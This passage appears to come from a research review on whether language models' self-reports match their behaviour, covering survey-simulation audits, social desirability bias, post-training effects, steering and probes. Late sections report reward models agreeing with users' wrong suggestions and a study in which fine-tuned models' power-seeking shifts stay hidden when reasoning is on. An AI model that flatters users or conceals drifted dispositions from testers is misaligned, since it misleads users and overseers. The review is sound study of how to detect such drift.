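
Models also misdescribe their choices when there is no obvious way to look good. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They swapped the order of the options to cancel any preference for A or B. They used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. These weights predicted 80 per cent of new choices. But the attribute a model named as most important was the one with the greatest estimated weight only 61 per cent of the time. For GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning, the figures were 87 and 37 per cent.

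Some of the mismatch must come from the estimates, especially when two attributes matter almost equally. Some may also arise because naming safety sounds better than naming ease of maintenance, but a model would gain little from misreporting most of these choices. Freedman and Toni think models have a limited ability to describe what drives their decisions.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found a similar problem in medical diagnosis. They asked a model how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately whether it would diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. From these answers they estimated how costly the model treated each kind of error as being. Leaving deferral aside, it pays to diagnose the disease once its probability p satisfies

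p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed case. A model that starts diagnosing at 20 per cent acts as though a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. If it says that the two are equally bad, its stated rule would make it wait until 50 per cent. All the models struggled to describe the costs implied by their decisions, and to adopt different costs when told to. The estimates do rely on the probabilities that the models reported, although Yamin and colleagues got similar results when they elicited them in other ways.

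### What would identify flattery

The correlation between self-report and behaviour doesn't show whether models present themselves too favourably, though a low one is often taken as a sign that they do. Suppose three models have helpfulness levels of 2, 3 and 4, judged from their behaviour on a five-point scale. If they rate themselves 3, 4 and 5, they all exaggerate by a point, yet the correlation is 1. If they rate themselves 3.5, 2 and 3.5, their average is right and the correlation is 0. Detecting exaggeration requires measuring self-report and behaviour on the same scale and checking whether the self-ratings are higher. Contreras compared models with the panel average, which can't show whether the panel as a whole exaggerates.

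The behavioural measure can also be inaccurate. A trait is a tendency across many situations, and one card game is a small sample of them. Tasks can also have response biases, as Meyer and colleagues found with gambles. Wang and colleagues corrected for large position biases in several models' choices of task. Alexander and Kling asked models to advise a household on whether to vote for a yearly water-quality tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes at every price up to $3,000 for a household earning $75,000. When it was asked instead for the most that a household earning $100,000 should pay, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The researchers had not yet swapped the order of "yes" and "no", so a bias towards "yes" may explain its votes. Comparing the model's behaviour with each answer would give a different gap, and neither gap would necessarily be due to flattery.

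A better experiment would combine a measure of behaviour with a change in how the questions are presented. Salecha's experiment, for example, left open whether GPT-4's answers were more accurate when it saw one item at a time or 20. Observers could test this by rating GPT-4's replies to ordinary users on the same five-point scale. If the ratings were closer to the one-item answers, the shift in the 20-item answers would be bias. If they were closer to the 20-item answers, the model would have been underrating itself when it saw one item at a time. At least some of the observers would have to be people, in case model judges share the bias.

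## Comparing model answers with human survey data

A researcher can check a language model's conscientiousness score only against the model's behaviour, because there is no independent record of how conscientious the model is. Checking is easier when the model answers as a particular person. If the prompt describes a 46-year-old manager at a services company, and that manager has filled in the same questionnaire, the researcher can compare the two sets of answers.

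Market researchers and social scientists simulate survey respondents with language models because surveying people is slow and expensive. Some early results were encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that in 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies, and that its answers correlated with the human data at 0.90 to 0.94.

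Comparing a model's answers with human survey data tests whether the model can reproduce a population's answers, not whether it has a particular trait. A model could reproduce the answers of timid people without being timid, just as a bold actor can play a timid character convincingly. A model with a stable character of its own could also reproduce human answers poorly.

The human answers are also self-reports, so they can be biased too. Suppose employees rate their own diligence at 4.2 on average, while an accurate observer would rate it at 3.8. A model that answers 4.2 reproduces the employees' inflated self-ratings, while one that answers 3.8 appears to be off by 0.4 even though it is closer to the truth. The first model is more useful for forecasting the survey, and the second for estimating how diligent the employees are.

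### An audit with 263 employees

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items about change at work, engagement and performance in a 2020 online survey. Each model received profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education, position and sector, but none of their answers. For each profile, the model answered all 68 items at once. The first version of this audit contained the acquiescence error described earlier, so the figures here come from the corrected version.

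The researchers combined five comparisons into one similarity score between 0 and 1:

S = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G

D compares how often each answer occurs, C compares the correlations between items, and R compares the internal consistency of one scale. M compares the strength of a statistical path from attitudes through engagement to performance, and G compares the differences between groups such as managers and other staff.

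A score of 0.8 means little without something to compare it with. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) notes that many earlier studies never checked whether a simulated respondent is more informative than a lookup of how people with the same demographics usually answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė included several baselines that involve no language model. The most demanding is a Gaussian copula, which estimates from real answers how often people choose each option and how the items correlate, then generates artificial respondents with the same frequencies and correlations, without using the profiles.

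| Source of the answers | Overall score | Answer frequencies (D) | Item correlations (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 0.886 | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.824 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| MiniMax M3, the best model | 0.814 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest-scoring model | 0.586 | 0.749 | 0.666 |
| Each item drawn separately from human answers | 0.444 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

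The best model therefore only matched the copula, a statistical formula. But the copula had an advantage because it was fitted to data from 163 people who were also part of the reference group. In a follow-up from October 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored everything against the 100 profiled people alone. The copula then averaged 0.75, a second sample of 100 real people averaged 0.79, and the best language model reached 0.84. A model can't really resemble these employees more than other employees do, so with samples this small the overall score can't rank the best models against people.

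In a different test, the researchers trained classifiers to tell real respondents from simulated ones. The classifiers did this easily for all 37 models, with a median AUC of 0.99 and a minimum of 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5. But the classifiers could not distinguish real respondents from those generated by the copula.

The models' answers did reflect some patterns in the population. Changing a profile from non-manager to manager, or the reverse, shifted the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, almost always in the right direction. The real difference between the two groups was 0.46. Changing the gender shifted the answers by only 0.06, and the human data showed no significant gender difference.

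### Answers closer to the middle

The simulated employees differed from the real ones mainly in how they used the scale.

| Measure | Employees | Average of 37 models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of one respondent's answers, in scale points | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Answers at either end of the scale | 27% | about 5% |
| Answers at the midpoint | 21% | about 38% |
| Shift towards agreement, in human standard deviations | 0 | +0.24 |

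Acquiescence, measured with the half-sum formula for response bias, was small, though it ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models agreed a little less than the employees did, and all four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models agreed more.

Balanced keying can't detect the compression of the models' answers toward the midpoint. If a person answers 5 to favourable statements and 1 to unfavourable ones, and the model answers 4 and 2, both average 3 across the two kinds of item. The prompt already included an instruction to use the full scale, because several models had mostly answered 3 in pilot runs.

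Compression also makes socially desirable answers harder to detect. The employees were mostly positive about change, so pulling every answer towards the middle makes the simulated employees less positive. The follow-up found this pattern in its 47 text-generating models, with the typical model agreeing less than people did with favourable statements about change and more with unfavourable ones. A shift towards socially desirable answers could still be present but hidden by a larger shift towards the middle. The prompt also included an instruction not to adjust answers to be socially desirable.

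On the item "I don't like changes", a model could come close to the human average without reproducing the differences between people. Thirty employees gave the item an average of 2.07, with a standard deviation of 0.83. GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts, so its average was nearly right but its answers barely varied. Gemini 3 Flash used all five answers, but they didn't match those of the people it was simulating. It relied on one line of the profile, the person's rating of how relevant recent changes were to them, and its answers correlated at −0.94 with that rating. Across 31 models, the average correlation with the rating was −0.72, compared with −0.14 in the full human sample. The models' answers correlated at only 0.05 with those of the people they were simulating.

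No method could have predicted individuals' answers very well from these profiles. In the follow-up, a regression that used the same profile fields and the answers of 163 other people predicted a person's answers only 1.0 per cent better than the overall answer frequencies did. A model that makes its characters differ greatly based on so little information will often be wrong.

The models' answers were also too consistent across items. In the follow-up, the average correlation between items was 0.36 for the typical text-generating model and 0.22 for the employees. In the original audit, Cronbach's alpha exceeded the human value in 79 per cent of comparisons. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute this partly to the narrow range of answers, but shrinking all answers towards the midpoint by the same proportion leaves correlations unchanged. They also suggest, more convincingly, that a model reduces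 the profile to one general impression, such as "hardworking", and applies it to items that people answer differently. Putting all 68 items in one prompt may add to this, as with the larger batches in Salecha's experiment.

The follow-up compared successive releases in ten product lines. In five of them, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor by a margin larger than the noise, and none scored higher by such a margin. The newer models also seemed to compress the scale more, although the researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory.

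### Agreement that may be misreading

The follow-up mainly concerned 14 decision models, a new type of language model that returns a probability for every point on a scale instead of text. For example, when asked how often one employee plans work to finish on time, a model called Jev 1.13 gave 1 per cent to "never", 15 to "rarely", 53 to "sometimes", 30 to "often" and 1 to "always". With these answers scored from 1 to 5, the expected score was 3.15, which the researchers rounded to 3.

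Most of these models agreed with the items more than the text-generating models did, and the researchers calculated the shift separately for each item direction. The figures below are differences from the employees' scores, in standard deviations of the human agreement measure. The first column is the average of the other two.

| Model | Overall shift | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items |
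|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.54 | +3.41 | +3.68 |
| Jev 1.13 | +1.01 | +1.10 | +0.92 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | +2.68 | −0.85 | +6.20 |
| Kev 4B | +1.57 | +0.18 | +2.95 |
| Decider v1 27B | +1.08 | +0.18 | +1.99 |

A model that tends to agree with statements in general should give higher answers on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as Solar Decide Flash, Jev and two other models did. In seven of the 14 models, however, most or all of the shift came from reverse-keyed items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think these models misread reversed statements. On "I usually resist new ideas", the employees averaged 1.86 and Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86, as though the statement were about welcoming new ideas. Most of the 14 models also spread their probabilities more widely on reverse-keyed items, which is consistent with trouble reading them.

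Misreading could explain the split, but so could compression combined with agreement. Suppose people average 4 on favourable statements and 2 on unfavourable ones. A model that misreads half of the unfavourable ones, as in the earlier example, would average 4 and 3. A model that reads everything correctly would get the same averages if it pulled its answers halfway to the midpoint, giving 3.5 and 2.5, and then added half a point of agreement to both. The second explanation is realistic, since most of the decision models chose the midpoint clearly more often than people did. Comparing reversed items with and without a negation would help to separate the two explanations. Meyer and colleagues made that comparison on their own panel and found that negation explained very little.

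How the researchers collected the answers also mattered. GPT-6 Luna can either write its answers or return probabilities, and its shift towards agreement was 0.53 with written answers and 1.48 with probabilities. The two prompts also differed in language, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both went to the same underlying model.

### Prompts meant to reduce approved answers

Political questions gave clearer signs of social desirability bias. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) simulated the 5,441 respondents in their data from the 2020 American National Election Studies. They asked ten questions, including whether the government should spend more on helping people pay for health insurance. They drew each simulated respondent's eight attributes separately, at the rates found in the survey, so the simulated respondents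 don't correspond to real people and only the totals can be compared.

On nine of the questions the researchers identified a socially desirable end and calculated a desirability gap:

D = (S_model − S_people) / Z

For questions with unordered options, S is the share choosing the desirable option and Z is 1. If 60 per cent of people and 80 per cent of simulated people choose it, the gap D is 0.20. For ordered scales, S is the average answer and Z is the length of the scale. With the original wording, the average gap was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini, so all three leaned towards desirable answers more than the survey respondents did.

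Chapala and colleagues then tried several changes to the prompt:

- asking in the third person how "this respondent" would answer
- combining the third person, on some questions, with more neutral wording and relabelled options
- reversing the question
- telling the model to value logic and objectivity
- assuring it that there are no desirable answers and asking it to be sincere

The table shows how each change affected the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. Negative numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks changes whose 95 per cent interval across questions excludes zero.

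| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (size of the gap) | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Third person only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Third person and other edits | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed question (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Appeal to logic | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Appeal to sincerity | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

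Wording the questions in the third person was the most reliable change, and it removed about a fifth of the gap in two of the three models. It may work by making the question seem less like an evaluation. It also makes clear that the task is to predict somebody else's answer, which could narrow the gap even if the bias has nothing to do with evaluation.

Asking GPT-4.1 mini to be sincere widened its gap by about a third. Chapala and colleagues suggest that such instructions may draw attention to being evaluated, but they did not test this. The reversed questions did badly partly because some were not true opposites, so a person could approve of what both versions described. For example, one question asked about families in which the man has a job and the woman looks after the home, and its reversed version asked about couples who share both kinds of work.

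Part of the gap between model and human answers may be political. On every question with a socially desirable end of the scale, that end was also the more left-leaning one, so a model that leans left would show the same gap. Political leaning is less likely to explain the gap on drug addiction, where left and right differ only weakly. GPT-4.1 mini's gap there was 0.30, and asking in the third person reduced it by 0.06. The human respondents may also have given socially desirable answers, in which case the gap measures only how much further the models went in that direction.

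The third-person and neutral wording helped on the same questions in the 2024 survey, but it transferred less well to other countries. Chapala and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on World Values Survey questions from the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. Only two of the eight questions with a socially desirable end of the scale showed both a smaller gap towards approved answers and an overall distribution closer to the human one in all three countries under the new wording.

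Prompting also had limited success in reducing compression. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told six of their models to answer with the natural variability of a real person, use the ends of the scale and not be too agreeable. The spread of answers rose from 0.82 to 0.99, closing about half the gap to the human value of 1.19, but the shift towards agreement grew from 0.21 to 0.33. Showing the models three real people's complete answers made almost no difference.

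### Models and people describing themselves

An assigned profile can change a model's answers so much that they are a poor guide to how it behaves without one. When Chapala and colleagues removed the profiles, GPT-4.1 mini's distance from the human answers nearly tripled, from 0.090 to 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1. Profiles also make models respond more consistently to the direction of a question. In the Lithuanian audit, 31 models each answered repeatedly as 30 employees, and every model's answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should. Across Meyer's 56 models, which had no assigned profiles, the average answers to the two kinds of item correlated positively.

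According to *Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 press release from Mainz University, Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff asked seven models and 70 people to describe themselves, using the same questionnaires and open questions in German. They questioned each model ten times. The models, which included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3, described themselves fairly consistently, and as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

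The human answers show what people say about themselves, but they can't show whether the models' more favourable descriptions were accurate. Repeated runs of a model don't count as separate respondents, so the comparison is between seven models and 70 people.

Ten human raters then read the answers to the open questions and rated the models higher than the people on every trait, especially emotional stability. The models had written these answers in their own words, so a preference for high numbers is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the raters saw only what each model wrote about itself, and a flattering self-description could have impressed them as much as an accurate one.

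## Evidence from training and from internal states

The experiments so far show when models' answers shift, but most don't establish why. At least four causes are possible. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, including their descriptions of themselves. In post-training, developers usually train the model towards answers that people have judged to be better. Many developers also train the model towards a character they have described in writing. Finally, a model answers a rating question by giving a probability to each possible next token (a number, letter or word), and it may favour "4" or "A" for reasons unrelated to the question.

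The table shows what each cause would lead us to expect. These predictions are inferences from how training works, not experimental results.

| Possible cause | Base model, before post-training | Post-trained model | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Bias already present | Much the same | Similar across models, since their training text overlaps |
| People's preference ratings | Weak or absent | Clearly present | Shared, towards agreement and approved answers |
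| Character training | Absent | Present on the traits the developer chose | Varies by developer |
| Choice of answer token | Present | Present, perhaps altered | Either way, and sensitive to labels |

### The same models before and after post-training

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared four base models from the Gemma and Qwen families with their post-trained versions. Base models often fail to answer in the requested format, so the researchers used the probability of each numbered option, averaged over both orders of the scale. After post-training, scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. Gemma 3 4B's benevolence score rose by 2.22 points on a six-point scale, while Qwen 2.5 7B's hardly changed.

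A growing tendency to agree could explain part of the rise in the two values, because the values questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items. It can't explain the average rise of 0.56 points in agreeableness. Four of the nine agreeableness items are reverse-keyed, so by Meyer's equation a change in response bias changes the score by only a ninth as much. To produce that rise, the bias would have to grow by about five points, more than the length of the scale. This is good evidence that post-training moves self-descriptions towards approved answers, though it comes from only four pairs of models.

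Han and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than base models. They found no significant difference in extraversion or conscientiousness, so the shift may not cover every socially desirable trait. In their logistic regression, a rise of one standard deviation in openness multiplied the odds that a model was instruction-tuned by about 4.4. They describe the coefficient, about 1.5, as a gap in standard deviations, but it is a change in log-odds.

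Song and colleagues tested whether the models had also become kinder, using real requests for advice, each with five possible replies that human raters had linked to particular values and traits. They calculated how likely each model was to write each reply. After post-training, the scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in seven cases and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Post-training changed which replies the models favoured in a similar way across the four pairs, but that change was not consistently related to the change in questionnaire results.

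This second measure has a weakness. Replies linked to the same value were no more similar in probability than randomly grouped replies, although people's ratings of the same replies did show a pattern. The models may have no stable values of this kind, or the probability of a fixed reply may depend mostly on its length and phrasing, in which case the measure might not detect a real gain in kindness.

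Song and colleagues also reworded the questionnaire items to make their subject less obvious. An item about wanting to be rich became one about wanting a bank balance that grows every year. With the original wording, the value each item measured explained 42 per cent of the variation in the base models' answers and 61 per cent in the post-trained models'. With the new wording, it explained 45 per cent in both. Post-training may therefore teach models to respond to familiar value words more than to the values themselves. The difference appeared in all four pairs of base and post-trained models, but with only four pairs the p-value can't be below 0.0625, and the personality questionnaire showed no consistent pattern.

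Post-training can shift the same judgment in different directions in different models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards allowing personal preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norm. Developers may disagree on such questions even if they agree that an assistant should be kind. But post-trained models have usually had both preference training and character training, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two.

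### Can post-training explain a two-sided bias?

Meyer and colleagues doubt that post-training caused the response bias they found, because the bias ran in both directions. This is conjecture, since their panel included no base models. Post-training better explains a shift towards approved answers, which all the models could easily share, and Song's results support this explanation.

Post-training could contribute to the bias even if some models are biased in one direction and some in the other. Suppose three base models have biases of −0.6, 0 and +0.6, and post-training adds 0.2 to each. The biases become −0.4, +0.2 and +0.8, which are still on both sides of zero. Post-training could also push different models in different directions, and it seems to have pushed Llama 3.1 towards "no" in the moral dilemmas.

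Such uneven pushes may come from the reward model, a separate model that learns from people's preferences and scores a language model's answers during training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked, and found position biases in all five. When the researchers moved the correct answer among positions A to D, the results deviated by 2 to 28 per cent depending on the position. An older model had a strong bias towards the last option, and some reward models were also biased towards particular numbers on a rating scale.

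The reward models also differed in the direction of their biases. The older one favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that attempts to remove the bias towards long answers overcorrected. All five models also tended to agree with users. On questions that a reward model had answered correctly by itself, it preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 per cent of the time.

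These results make it plausible that post-training produces biases in both directions, but Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models inherit them. A reward model's preference for position C can affect training only on tasks that list options, and much of post-training is ordinary conversation.

How a model chooses tokens would most easily explain why a bias changes when letters replace words. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* treats the preference for "yes" or "no" as a bias of this kind, which calibration can often remove. It also cites evidence that post-training alters such effects. In the survey experiment with misspelled questions, training on human preferences made models less sensitive to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to the misspellings. None of this explains why one model leans towards high numbers and another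 towards low ones. Researchers could find out when this bias begins by giving a balanced questionnaire to matched base and post-trained models and calculating the bias for each.

### Changing the answers from inside

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that separates, say, cautious text from bold text. They can then use a probe to measure how far a model's activations lie along that direction, or steer the model by adding the direction to its activations and checking whether the output changes.

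Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models while they answered two questionnaires and played two gambling games, one with cards and one with balloons that can burst. The researchers counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random steering directions produced.

| Source of the direction | Changed self-reports | Changed gambling |
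|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or Big Five traits | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

The instructions seemed to affect both self-reports and gambling, but only 32 per cent of their effect on gambling remained after the researchers removed surface cues such as a preference for larger quantities. The researchers also combined one direction that changed self-reports with another that changed gambling. When they reversed one of the two, the models described themselves as cautious while gambling boldly, or as bold while gambling cautiously, in 69 to 89 per cent of combinations.

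The researchers made the same internal change in both questionnaires and games, so this result makes it less likely that self-reports and behaviour differ only because the two formats put a model in different states. However, a direction taken from choices in one game kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other, so it was closer to a habit specific to that game than to a general disposition. The result doesn't show that the models have a true appetite for risk that their self-reports misdescribe.

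The effect of steering can also depend on the prompt. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), adding an extraversion direction changed which personality statements a model chose. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the same steering had no visible effect, and the model kept answering in character.

Neither experiment changes social desirability itself. Fein and colleagues came closer with their reward models. They subtracted one direction from the activations, which clearly reduced position bias in three of the five models. The same method couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Flattery may be similarly hard to separate from helpfulness in the language models that people talk to. Researchers could test this by removing a direction for socially approved answers and checking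 whether a model's agreeableness score falls while its replies to users stay just as considerate.

### A change that reasoning kept out of the answers

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) changed two small open models by a known amount and checked whether tests could detect the change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. The models then answered questions about whether they would accept more resources, access or autonomy than a task required.

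The first two rows of the table show how much less often Qwen gave the acceptable answer than a version trained only on correct advice. The third row shows an internal reading for power-seeking, as a share of its full shift between all-correct and all-harmful training. The last two rows show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
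|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptable answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in acceptable answers, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

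Llama behaved like Qwen with reasoning off, falling 19 points at 75 per cent harmful and 31 points at 100 per cent.

A tester who used only the reasoning setting would have concluded that training on 75 per cent harmful advice had no effect. That score was accurate, because the model also rarely gave harmful medical advice with reasoning on. But it applied only to that setting, and operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. Similarly, two models with the same personality score in one setting may differ in another.

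Reasoning also raised the score of the version trained on correct advice, from 84 to 97 per cent acceptable answers. This left less room for differences to show, but it can't account for a gap of 30 points. Kaplan's main procedure may also have hidden some of the change, because it discarded replies that ran out of space and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the score fell by about 4 points at 75 per cent harmful.

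None of this shows that the model was hiding its intentions. A model doing so might be expected to reason in favour of taking the extra resources and then give an acceptable answer. At 75 per cent harmful, only 6 of 349 replies fit that pattern. At 100 per cent, the more common mismatch was acceptable reasoning followed by an unacceptable answer. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to reduce the change, from 23 points to about 15, though this result is less certain. The model's own reasoning, at the same length, reduced it to about 5.

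Kaplan suggests two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mostly changed how the model answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also make the developer's earlier safety training influence the answers again. Neither explanation requires any intention to deceive, but both are untested. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first. Kaplan's check of the reasoning was coarse, and the study did not test models that deliberately hide a change.

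### Internal readings need validation too

Kaplan took the internal readings from the prompt with reasoning switched off, so it isn't surprising that they matched the answers given without reasoning. That match is weak evidence that the readings show the model's real disposition and that its answers disguise it. The readings were also not specific to power-seeking. Training on correct advice alone moved Qwen's reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making its answers on these questions any worse. Someone who saw only the reading might have mistaken a harmless change for a dangerous one.

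Asking a question can also change what a probe measures. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations, and compared the ratings with probe readings for the same states. Where the two were clearly related, probe readings taken before the question explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings, and those taken after it explained 13.6 per cent. The question shifted the probe readings by about three standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply.

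Steering along a probe's direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the models seem to use the information the probes detect when they answer. But a rating was most strongly related to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 cases. For example, a happiness rating could follow the probe for interest more closely than the probe for happiness.

Martorell and Bianchi validated their probes by steering the models and asking a separate model which of two replies sounded, for example, happier. It chose the expected reply 82 per cent of the time in the typical case. This shows that the probes are related to how happy a reply sounds, but not that the model has a lasting mood or feels anything. Whether a measure passes validation also depends on what researchers check it against. The directions that Kocielnik and colleagues took from trait descriptions would pass a check against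 questionnaire answers but fail one against gambling choices.
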